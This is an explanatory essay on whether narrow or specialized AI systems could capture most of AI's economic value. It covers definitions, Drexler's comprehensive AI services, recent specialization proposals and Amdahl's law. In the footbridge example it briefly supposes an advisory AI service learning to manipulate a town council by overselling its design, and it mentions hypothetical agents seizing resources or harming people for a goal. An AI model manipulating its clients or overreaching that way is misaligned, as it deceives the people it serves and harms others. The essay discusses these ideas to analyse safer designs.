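# Whether narrow or specialized AI systems can capture most of AI's economic value

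## What counts as narrow, and what counts as economic value

Narrow AI systems do one job, or a few closely related ones. A bank's fraud detector flags suspicious card payments and can do nothing else. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can use the same underlying model to draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program.

Some people hold that systems built for single domains could deliver most of AI's economic value. If so, the world could have new medicines and cheaper services without building general systems or facing the dangers that many researchers attribute to them. Others reply that most of the value comes from generality, so restricting AI to narrow systems would sacrifice much of that value, or would not last because somebody would always have a reason to build general ones. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes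 from people using "narrow" and "value" to mean different things.

### The vocabulary

A *narrow system* is an AI system trained for one domain and unable to work outside it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives everyday examples: models that score credit risk, predict which customers will leave, or detect fraud. Such models often outperform human judgment at these tasks, but a credit-risk model cannot summarize an earnings call. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a well-known scientific example.

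A *general-purpose model* is a model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task, like the one behind a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is a base model that contains a wide range of information but isn't specialized for any particular task. A further stage, post-training, prepares it for use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most companies start from a model made by someone else.

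Developers usually make a *specialized model* by *fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on data or tasks from one domain. A hospital might train a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. The resulting model is better in its domain and often worse elsewhere. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, released a specialized model in August 2026. In *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, Constantin (2026) reports that Harvey built it by further training Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and that Decagon, whose AI answers customer-service questions, now sends 80% of customer queries to its own models. Developers can also make a cheaper model by *distillation*, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a small model trained on a large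 model's answers to a hundred thousand customer emails can pick up much of the skill.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were frontier models in July 2026. A *small model* has far fewer parameters than a frontier model and can be general or specialized. A model that suggests replies on a phone without an internet connection has to be small. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A clinic can run one on its own computer without sending patient records outside the building.

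Companies measure and pay for model use by the *token*, a unit of text of about three quarters of a word. News reports sometimes substitute words for tokens. *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026) compares $50 for a million words from Anthropic with 87 cents from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists $50 as the price of a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5, which is only about 750,000 words. When prices differ this much, *routing* saves money by using software to send each request to the cheapest model judged able to handle it. For example, "When do you open?" goes to a cheap model, and a disputed refund goes to an expensive one.

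The remaining terms concern who is in charge. *Tool AI* assists people who direct it and does not act on its own. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, but the driver steers. An *agent* pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. Given a budget and travel dates, it could search for flights, compare hotels and pay for them. *Comprehensive AI services* is the researcher Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as a growing set of task-specific services, with no single general agent at its center. A family planning a holiday would use one service for flights, another for translation and a third for insurance.

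### Four properties that come apart

When people call a system "narrow", they may be referring to any of four properties. Breadth of training is how varied the model's training data was. Breadth of use is how many kinds of work the system's owner gives it. Size is the number of parameters, and autonomy is how much the system does without direction.

A narrow AI system can be more autonomous than a general one. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy and generality separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy, because it does all of the driving itself under the right conditions, and a 2 for generality, because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of late 2022, gets a 3 for generality, because it could do many kinds of tasks, and a 2 for autonomy, because it did nothing until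 a person typed.

The scale measures what a system can do. For the economic question, it also helps to separate what the model learned from what its owner uses it for, as these five cases show.

| Case | Breadth of training | Breadth of use | Size | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One domain | One domain | Small beside a frontier model | Low: it returns a structure and stops |
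| Support model fine-tuned from a general one | Broad, then one domain | One domain | Often small, sometimes huge | Low to middling: it answers, and may issue refunds |
| Small general model on a phone | Broad | Broad | Small | Low |
| Frontier model used only to summarize meetings | Broad | One task | Very large | Low |
| Frontier agent | Broad | Broad | Very large | High |

Only the protein-structure predictor is a narrow system. The meeting summarizer is the example most likely to be mistaken for one. Hasan and colleagues describe a real one at the bank Morgan Stanley, where a tool called Debrief turns an adviser's client meeting into a summary, a draft email and an updated customer record, work that used to take half an hour. The tool looks narrow to the adviser, but it runs on a large language model, and only the instructions and screens the bank has added make it narrow. With different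 instructions and screens, the same model would do different work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that agents built on one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and setting people give them.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is somewhat blurry. A taxonomy by Morris and colleagues, summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), classifies protein-structure prediction as a narrow capability. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI similarly, as a model designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, but they list AlphaFold 3 as *general-purpose* because people can adapt such models to other tasks, like predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. That is fair within biology, but those tasks all involve molecules, and AlphaFold can't be adapted to draft a legal contract. In a dispute about the whole economy,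 it belongs with the narrow systems. BloombergGPT is harder to classify. Hasan and colleagues describe it as a language model of 50 billion parameters trained mainly on financial news, filings and prices, but it also worked outside finance, though less well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are surely right that generality comes in degrees, and an argument that depends on exactly where the line falls is probably weak.

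### Why a cheap general model is not a narrow one

In 2026 a number of companies changed AI suppliers to save money, a trend Ruwitch (2026) reports on in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Such moves do not by themselves show that the economy can get by on narrow AI.

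Judged by the four properties, Lindy still uses a general model after moving from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Both companies train their models on broad data. The switch changed Lindy's supplier and its bill, but did not itself reduce the range of work Lindy gave its model or the freedom with which the model acted. The new model may be smaller, but it is hardly a specialist. DeepSeek R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

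Open-weight models can be large and expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Taboga concludes that it is "a near-frontier model priced like one." *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that, as of July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, were recent general-purpose models.

Harvey's case is a little different, because Harvey did specialize. But it needed a general model to start from, and Kimi K3 still has the breadth it acquired in pre-training, even though lawyers have no use for most of it. A company can therefore buy something cheap, open, small or single-purpose, or even all four, and still be a customer of general-purpose AI.

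### Three measures of value

"Economic value" can mean sellers' revenue, what users gain beyond the price they pay, or output the economy would not otherwise have produced. These three amounts can differ widely.

Suppose a program analyzes photographs of leaves to determine which day apple growers should spray. Ten thousand growers use it, and each harvests an extra $2,000 worth of apples a year at no other cost, which raises the country's output by $20 million. The program is easy to copy, so competition has pushed its price down to $20 a year. Sellers take in $200,000 in total, and the growers keep the other $19.8 million. Now suppose the same growers also pay $600 a year for a general assistant that does paperwork worth $700 to each of them. The assistant brings in $6 million, thirty times as much as the spraying program. Ranking the two by revenue would therefore put the assistant first,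 even though it creates $7 million in value, about a third as much as the spraying program.

Output can also be a misleading measure of value. If the spraying program saved growers some unpaid evenings of worry but added no apples, they might value it just as highly, yet gross domestic product (GDP) would barely change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that GDP adds up everything a country produces in a year, using price as the stand-in for value. GDP mostly leaves out the gain above the price, which economists call consumer surplus when the buyers are consumers.

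The example favors the narrow system, but a free chatbot has the same economics, and survey data give an estimate of its value to users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the smallest payment users would accept averaged $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year in the United States alone. By comparison, consumers worldwide paid the main providers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. A repeat of the survey in July 2026 put the surplus at $183 billion, up 58% in a year.

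These figures deserve some caution because the offers were hypothetical. The median was only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true average may be higher. The revenue figure also leaves out what businesses pay. The survey is further limited as a measure of narrow AI's value, because people can put a price only on what they notice, and every tool named in the question is general-purpose. Nobody asked these users what they would want in return for giving up fraud detection on their bank cards, and most of them could not have said.

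The usual way to estimate AI's added output is to forecast it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, but warns that the data behind the projection are limited. GDP estimates like this include the extra output when AI helps an accountant work faster, but not the enjoyment a hobbyist gets from using it.

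Token counts sometimes serve as a fourth measure, but they are worse than the other three. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that cheap open models handled high volumes while customers kept paying far more for closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A large share of tokens can therefore represent a small share of spending. *State of AI* infers that the closed models do the high-value tasks, but it observes only their price, and the example of the apple growers shows that price can reveal little about value.

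### Two readings of the question

Whether narrow systems can capture most of AI's economic value is two questions: what share of the value they could deliver if they were the only AI available, and what share they will win in a free market where general-purpose models are also sold.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the growers' general assistant learns to give spraying advice as good as the specialist program's, at no extra charge, and the growers cancel the program to save money. The market share of narrow systems in apple-spraying falls to zero, but the share they could deliver stays the same. Narrow systems might also win most of today's sales yet be able to deliver only a small part of what AI will eventually be worth, if the largest gains turn out to require systems that can do almost any kind of work.

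Evidence about whether narrow systems will capture most of AI's economic value is often weak evidence about whether they could. Sales figures show what buyers chose given the products and prices available at the time, but not how those buyers would have managed without general models. A laboratory test in which a specialized system beats a general one doesn't show whether anyone will buy the specialized system.

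For people worried about advanced AI, the share of AI's economic value that narrow systems could deliver matters because, if it is large, a society that declined to build general systems would give up little. The share that narrow systems would win without intervention bears on whether that restraint would need enforcing, because buyers who prefer general systems will keep paying for them however good the narrow ones are.

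## The case for many specialized services

The most developed argument that specialized AI systems could do nearly everything people want is Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler was responding to most people then worried about advanced AI, who expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can do any intellectual task, rewrites itself to become more capable, and pursues its own goals in the world. He thinks they relied too much on the human mind as a model, because people had only encountered high intelligence in minds and assumed that machine intelligence would take the same form.

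Eric Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services. He expects these services to far outperform people at almost everything, including AI research, but he thinks the world can do without a single self-improving agent at the center.

### AI development as a source of services

A service, in this sense, is a task done for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated or another program that needs a photograph labeled.

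Research and development produces the services. Researchers find better components, such as training algorithms and network designs. Developers choose and combine components, train the result on data for a particular task, then test and release it. Users' experience informs the next version. Every stage breaks down into smaller tasks, and software already did some of these when Drexler was writing. His examples from 2017 include programs that search for better network designs or training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

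If advances in AI let people automate any human task, people will also be able to automate the parts of AI research they still do by hand. They would automate these tasks one after another, and each success would speed up work on the rest. In the limit, AI technology would improve with hardly any human labor. This is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, except that no machine improves itself. Instead, separate programs design chips, write tests, and look for better training methods. Together they speed up the whole field, though none needs the knowledge the others use.

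The first premise is open to dispute, but the people Drexler was addressing already accepted it, since an AGI agent that improves itself would also have to automate every part of AI research. If some part resists automation, it holds back the agent as much as the services.

The argument also depends on separating learning from competence. People learn as they work, but a very capable machine doesn't have to. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. Similarly, developers often train a system and then freeze it before shipping it, so that it does its job without learning anything new. A self-driving car can run on fixed software while a central process learns from the millions of miles that the whole fleet drives in a day, and then sends every car an upgrade.

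### How the set can be general when no member is

General intelligence requires the ability to take on new tasks, which a frozen translation program lacks. Drexler locates this ability in services that develop new services. When no existing service can meet a request, development services work out what the client wants, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, build it, test it and monitor its performance. The new service then joins the collection. Over time, the collection can do more or less whatever people ask, though each service remains limited.

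Companies already divide work among specialists. Running a chemical business takes organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and nobody masters all four. Employees can learn these subjects separately because the subjects overlap little, and their coordinator needs to know only a little about each. Drexler expects the same division of labor to be advantageous in machine learning.

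Somebody or something still has to find the right service for each request. He suggests picturing a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of it, as a tile covers part of a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are tasks for which nobody has built anything yet. This could be more than a picture. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar lists. If q is the vector for a task and k the vector for a service, a common measure of how well they match is the cosine of the angle between them:

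(q · k) / (|q| |k|)

A value near 1 means a close match, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated. Online retailers use this kind of matching to connect a shopper's query with one product among a billion. A request to translate a Portuguese lease would fall between translation and property law, and the system might use both services.

The scheme has the most difficulty with tasks like the lease, which need more than one service. Some system has to identify both services and then check that the translator's wording still matches the lawyer's interpretation. Drexler treats coordination as another service, and says that managing a set of tasks overlaps only a little with doing them. This seems right for the chemical business, but less obviously so for treating a patient with three interacting diseases, where each specialist's answer keeps changing the question for the others.

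### A footbridge designed by services

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. His version is abstract, so suppose a town wants a footbridge over its river.

1. A conversational service talks to the council, which says it wants something that looks light, takes wheelchairs and survives floods. The service turns these remarks, and a few sketches, into an informal description.
2. Another service turns the description into a specification: a span of 40 meters, a maximum slope of 1 in 20, a budget of $2 million. It comes back with questions, such as how high the river rose in the worst flood on record.
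3. A group of services generates designs, simulates each one under load and under flood, and scores it against the specification. Ten thousand candidates might become five.
4. Separate services attack the five survivors. One looks for structural flaws. Another predicts what residents will object to, such as a blocked towpath.
5. The council sees the options with their costs and risks, and chooses.
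6. After construction, reports on how the bridge behaves go back to the developers of the design services, and the design goes into a library for the next town.

No service in this list has the goal of getting a bridge built. The simulator's task ends when it returns the stresses in a beam. It may analyze beams better than any living engineer, but it doesn't need to plan beyond the calculation. Human direction doesn't slow the work down much either, because finding out what the town wants is part of designing the bridge.

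In the fifth step, a service that recommends designs could learn to manipulate the council. If developers reward it for good results in the world, it gains by overselling the design it recommends, because a rejected design produces no results. Drexler's remedy is to reward it for the quality of the results *given that the client follows the advice*. It then gains nothing from persuasion, because that quantity doesn't depend on how likely the client is to agree. He admits that competition could undermine this remedy, since towns might prefer to buy a more flattering adviser.

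Curing cancer is a less clearly defined goal than building a bridge, and writers on AI risk have used it to show how an agent might go wrong, for instance by stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole goal to one system. Different services could develop techniques, model cells, run experiments, allocate funding and treat patients, and the law already requires human approval for several of these tasks. This is a good answer to the claim that such a large project requires a single, broadly capable agent, but it doesn't establish that dividing the work is the fastest or cheapest way to do it.

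### What a single agent would add

People have given two reasons to think AGI agents are unavoidable. Self-improving AI might become an AGI agent even if nobody wanted it to, or such agents might be so valuable that people couldn't resist building them. Drexler answers the first by describing automated research in which no system improves itself.

His reply to the second is that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. No single service requires every ability, so no customer needs a system that has them all. Satisfying every customer does require a way of producing new abilities, but development services already provide that. An AGI agent would need the same machinery inside it, and enclosing the machinery in one agent would not make it simpler.

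He finds that combining the services into one system with its own goals brings mostly drawbacks. When the services are separate, engineers can test them one at a time, replace a bad one, and reuse a good one elsewhere. They can also ask two services for rival proposals and a third to find fault with both. All of this is harder in a single system.

He adds that competition should keep services focused, because a developer who wants a fast and cheap service will strip out whatever the task doesn't need. He writes that well-optimized components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." This argument holds only to the extent that developers actually remove the excess, and Harvey kept Kimi K3's broad capabilities in its legal model.

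Drexler presents all this both as a description of where AI development was heading and as advice about where it should go. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. For example, companies might build an agent even if services could deliver everything that it could.

### What general-purpose models changed

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model in the series that led to ChatGPT. The technology then developed in a direction the report had not foreseen. Drexler had described generality as "a challenge, not a default." He pointed out that different networks recognized faces, played Go and translated French, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge. Today one general-purpose model translates French, writes software and answers medical questions.

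Critics of the report have pressed this point. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks to automate, and training a model from scratch for each costs $50 million. Automating them all would cost $50 billion, and no one would train a model for a task worth only $20 million. If a company could instead train one general-purpose model for $5 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 million, automating all 1,000 would cost $6 billion. The $20 million task would then be worth automating, since adapting the model to it would cost only $1 million.

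Separate models automate tasks gradually, starting with the most profitable, but services that share a base model may automate very little until the base is good enough, and then a great deal at once. Only a few companies can afford to train the base, so an economy with thousands of AI services may depend on a handful of suppliers. A flaw in the base can also appear in every service built on it, which makes rival services less independent than they look. This matters particularly for Drexler's scheme, which relies on services to catch one another's mistakes.

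Specialization survives in this world for a different reason, which is that big models are expensive to run. After adapting one to a task, a developer will want to shrink it as far as the task allows. That may be a lot for translation, but it is probably very little for running a company.

A fair amount of the original case still holds, because a service needs a bounded task but can have broad knowledge. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, and he thought a translator would benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. The task is still bounded because it ends once the translation is produced. A general-purpose model set up only to translate fits this description. A defender of services can even welcome such models, since one broad model can fill many bounded roles at little extra cost.

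But this defense gives up the claim that there's little to gain from packing many abilities into a single system. Drexler wrote that the rewards for doing so were "difficult to see," but sharing the cost of training across those abilities is a very large reward. The defense also gives up narrowness. In 2019 a reader could take comprehensive AI services as a plan for an economy of narrow systems. The updated version is a plan for doing without a general *agent* in an economy whose services mostly run on general-purpose models, so it doesn't support avoiding those models altogether.

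### The value that services leave behind

Critics have also asked what happens if services capture only most of the value. Suppose AI could be worth $10 trillion a year, and services under human direction deliver 95% of that. The remaining 5% is $500 billion a year, which is a strong incentive for someone to build an agent that can capture it. People who think agents outcompete tools would estimate a much larger remainder.

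The order in which services and agents arrive also matters, because an agent that comes after services can add only what they have missed. If somebody discovered a single learning method that quickly mastered any task, the services stage might never happen, and nearly all the value would still be unclaimed when the first agent arrived. Drexler expects services to come first. He argues that any system that could rebuild itself could already help build other systems, and that its owners would use that ability first. General-purpose models make his prediction look less secure than it did, because they provide many abilities in one package before anyone has automated all of AI research.

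Drexler and his critics disagree less than it may seem about whether people will refrain from building AGI. He thinks that curiosity and old ambitions will draw people toward it, that advanced services will make it easier to build, and that it will probably arrive "unless actively prevented." When he says that AGI agents offer no compelling value, he means that the world would lose little without them, not that nobody will build one.

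### The claim that generality is intractable

Two papers from 2026 renew the case for specialization now that general-purpose models exist. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field is pursuing the wrong goal. In their view, people call human intelligence general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, can't compete with an ordinary chess program. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, plus a certain range of things they can learn.

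Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agrees with him. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that a brain with limited resources can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

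This is true, but it settles less than it seems to, because employers need the work of a few thousand occupations, not solutions to all possible problems. A system that could do all of that work would be general enough for any employer, even if it didn't meet a philosophical definition of general intelligence.

The same gap runs through the argument that generality is intractable. The paper leans on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. In symbols, for any two methods a and b,

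Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and y is the record of results after m tries. Averaged over everything, no method beats any other. A small case shows why. Take every possible three-day sequence of rain and sun, of which there are eight. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" predicts the third day correctly in four of the eight. So does the rule "tomorrow will be the opposite of today." If all sequences were equally likely, neither rule would be any use. In most real places weather tends to persist, so the first rule wins.

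The tasks in an economy have a great deal in common, including language, arithmetic, physical objects and what people tend to want. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a good method has to make assumptions about its problems, but it doesn't show that the assumptions suited to contract law are useless in accounting.

Goldfeder and colleagues give other reasons, some of them better. Spreading a fixed amount of training energy over more tasks leaves less for each. This trade-off is real, though the limit in which infinitely many tasks each get nothing is irrelevant to a finite economy. Training a model to do better at one task can also make it worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. The authors grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. People have to measure which effect is larger for a given pair of tasks.

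Advocates of specialized services also point out that planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, meaning that the computation grows impractically fast as the problem gets bigger, and that a specialized system can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. This sometimes works, but narrow problems can be just as intractable. Finding the shortest route through many delivery stops is a very narrow task and is intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies still find good routes every day.

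The design of many large AI models supports the case for specialization, but it also supports the case for general-purpose models. These models send each piece of text to a few specialized groups of parameters and leave the rest idle, which advocates of specialized services take as evidence that specialization works. Drexler drew the same lesson from a 2017 translation system with thousands of such "experts." But those experts had divided the work by fine points of grammar and meaning, so nobody could take one out and sell it as a legal service. Division of labor inside a general-purpose model is a reason to expect that model to work well.

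AlphaFold is their best example, and it does support a claim about quality. They say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. For high-stakes work such as medicine and scientific discovery, they want the strongest specialized systems available, which engineers would combine where necessary.

The new goal they propose for the field, however, is hardly a narrow system. *Superhuman adaptable intelligence* can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure success by how fast it picks up a new skill. They accept that specializing widely requires generic knowledge, which the system would acquire by learning from large amounts of unlabeled data, and they say outright that generality isn't "bad." The products would be specialists, but the system that makes them would be able to learn almost anything.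 This is close to Drexler's service of developing services, and people who fear general AI would want to know a lot about such a system before feeling reassured.

### Performance per unit of energy and cost

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing giant general-purpose models with "societies" of small models, each an expert in one field. A lightweight coordinating model splits up each question, sends the parts to the right experts, and combines and checks their answers. Parts of a question about a new drug, for example, might go to a biochemistry model and a legal model. The paper's argument for this design is largely about electricity.

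To make an expert model, developers first collect reliable texts from the field. From these they extract a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked facts such as "drug A targets protein B" and "protein B is overactive in disease C." A program then follows the links to write practice problems with worked reasoning, which in this example would conclude that drug A may treat disease C. Finally, the developers train a small model on the problems. In medicine, Belova and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 24,000 such problems significantly outperformed larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions across 15 medical areas. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in a related way beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions.

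These results are impressive for models of that size, but they are limited evidence. Frontier models have improved since those rivals were current. The small models also probably had an advantage, because the tests grade difficulty by the number of links a question requires, just as their training problems did.

From this the authors draw a general rule for choosing models. They want "task-relevant sufficiency" in place of maximum generality, and they write it as a formula. Choose the model M that maximizes

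P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

Here P(M) is the model's performance within a defined domain, E(M) is the energy it uses over its lifetime, C(M) is its economic cost, and λ is a weight that reflects the circumstances in which people will use the model. The goal is to get the most performance per unit of energy and money.

As written, the formula can rank a bad model first. Suppose a small model prepares a tax return for 10 cents and gets 90% of returns right, while a large one costs $1 and gets 99% right. If the denominator includes only price, the small model scores 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 and the large one scores 0.99 / 1 = 0.99. But if each wrong return costs the taxpayer $200, the small model's average cost is 10 cents plus $20 in errors, and the large model's is $1 plus $2, which is $17.10 less. A model that cost one cent and got half the returns right would score 50, higher than either.

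The term "sufficiency" suggests repairing the rule by setting a minimum performance first, then choosing the cheapest model that reaches it. With a minimum of 95%, the large model wins the tax contract. The repaired rule is sensible and will often favor small models, because plenty of work doesn't need 99%. But the choice then depends on the minimum, which varies from task to task with the cost of a mistake. A ratio of performance to cost leaves out the cost of mistakes, so it can easily favor a model that saves a dollar but loses a hundred dollars' worth of value.

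The formula's energy term is also less solid than it looks. Belova and colleagues cite an estimate that a long question to DeepSeek-R1 uses about 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers. The same model with the same workload uses about 7 on Microsoft's servers, so the fourfold difference comes from who runs it. A model of 8 billion parameters on a laptop can answer a short prompt with about 3 joules, less than a thousandth of a watt-hour, but Belova and colleagues rightly warn that comparing a short prompt with a long one isn't fair. The cost of running a model also includes energy, so a careless user of the formula will count it twice.

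The most important assumption is in the words "defined domain." Once the domain is fixed, a model gets no credit for anything it can do outside it, so breadth enters the formula only through its cost. A specialist is therefore bound to look good by this standard.

Some buyers know what they will need, so the assumption is harmless for them. A bank, for example, knows that it will be checking card payments next year. Other buyers don't know. Suppose a law office can send any request to a general model for $1, or pay $700 for a specialist model that handles one kind of request equally well for 50 cents. If the office reviews 140 leases a month, a lease specialist saves $70 a month and pays for itself in ten months. If it gets three questions a month about fishing rights, a specialist for those saves $1.50 a month and takes about 39 years to pay for itself. The office will therefore use the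 general model for fishing rights and every other rare request.

Questions that are rare in one office may still be common across all offices. If 10,000 offices each get three questions a month about fishing rights, one specialist serving them all saves $15,000 a month and covers its cost within two days. A large market can support very narrow services as long as buyers can find them, and Drexler's map of tasks was meant to help them do so.

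The reply works only for requests that recur in a recognizable form, which excludes cases like a divorce that involves a family company, a house abroad and a child with unusual medical needs. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that real problems often cross the boundaries between fields. In one of their examples, treating a patient with diabetic kidney disease may require five specialist models, covering diabetes, kidneys, hearts, drugs and clinical guidelines. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time, the coordinator splits the question up correctly 95% of the time, and any single error makes the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the society gets the case right 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%. They plan a verification stage to catch such errors, and they list coordination overhead among the main risks of their design. A good enough verifier could raise the figure a lot, but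 it would need knowledge that no single specialist needed, such as how a heart drug affects a kidney.

The coordinator is also a general-purpose model, though a small one, and the paper expects developers to fine-tune many of the experts from general-purpose models such as Llama. The proposed society therefore supports using small specialists wherever the work is predictable, with a broader model deciding what the work is.

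## The case that most of the value needs general systems

People who think that most of AI's value depends on generality often start with the work that narrow systems leave undone. At an insurance company, for example, an employee might spend ten hours on each storm damage claim: eight estimating the repairs from photographs and invoices, and two talking to the homeowner and deciding what to pay. If the company buys a narrow system that makes the estimate instantly, the employee can settle five claims in the time that one used to take. A better estimator can't increase that number, because each claim still needs two hours of the employee's time.

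### The work left to people

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

For the insurance claims, p is 0.8. An estimator ten times as fast as a person gives S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, and an infinitely fast one gives 5. If the company then automates one of the two remaining hours, p rises to 0.9 and the limit rises to 10. This second step adds more output than the first, even though it removes one hour of work instead of eight. So if the last few tasks require a general system, most of the value might well depend on having one.

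Economists have a version of the law for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen to GDP if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of it, while everything else stayed the same. GDP would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When σ is near 0, it hardly can, just as extra wheels don't make up for missing car bodies. When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast machine. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would then add only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the work AI could do at a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP. The gain from automating all of it perfectly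 depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. It would add less than 20% to GDP if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and 50% if σ is 1/2. If σ is 3/4, it would more than triple GDP.

They also estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate is fairly rough, since they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, and a σ of 0.1 lowers the figure to 57%. But it suggests that the number of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do the old ones.

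The need to automate many tasks doesn't imply that any single machine has to be general. Combine harvesters, welding robots and elevator controls each took over one job from people. Much of the growth since 1950 came from a widening collection of such narrow machines, which is close to what Drexler expects from AI services. Amdahl's law is an argument for automating the tasks still left to people, and it counts against narrow systems only if they can't do those tasks.

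Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold the economy back. Software alone can't do some of those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that is hard to automate include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Even a frontier model would need a very good robot to do these jobs, and parents would have to trust the robot with a kindergarten class.

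### Rearranging the work

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that companies can reorganize jobs around what machines do. Jones and Tonetti's calculation doesn't reassign the people whose work has disappeared. *Efficiency vs Capability*, a paper about automating AI research, has a formula in which those people move to the work that remains. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the most research that L people can produce, with unlimited computing power to help them, is

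L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α measures how much of the work AI can do. Set α to 0.8. If σ is close to 0, the limit is five times what the people could do alone, which is Amdahl's answer. If σ is 0.3, it is about ten times, and if σ is 1/2 it is 25 times. The limit rises because plentiful machine work can partly stand in for scarce human work. An insurance employee who can show a homeowner ten instant estimates for the same roof may need less time to argue about it. There is still a limit, but it can be much higher than the simple formula suggests.

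Companies can also save money by passing less work between people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats jobs as divisions of a series of tasks, and calculates the cost of each job as the skill it requires times the time it takes, including hand-offs. Suppose a claim needs an estimate, which takes a surveyor two hours at $60 an hour, and paperwork, which takes a clerk four hours at $20 an hour. One person who could do both would cost $80 an hour, or $480 in total. Two people who each lose an hour to the hand-off cost $180 plus $100, so the company divides the work and pays $280. Then a narrow system cuts the paperwork to 15 minutes. The company now pays $205 if it keeps both jobs, or $180 if it gives the whole claim to one person. The extra $25 saving comes from reorganizing the work, which Amdahl's formula doesn't account for.

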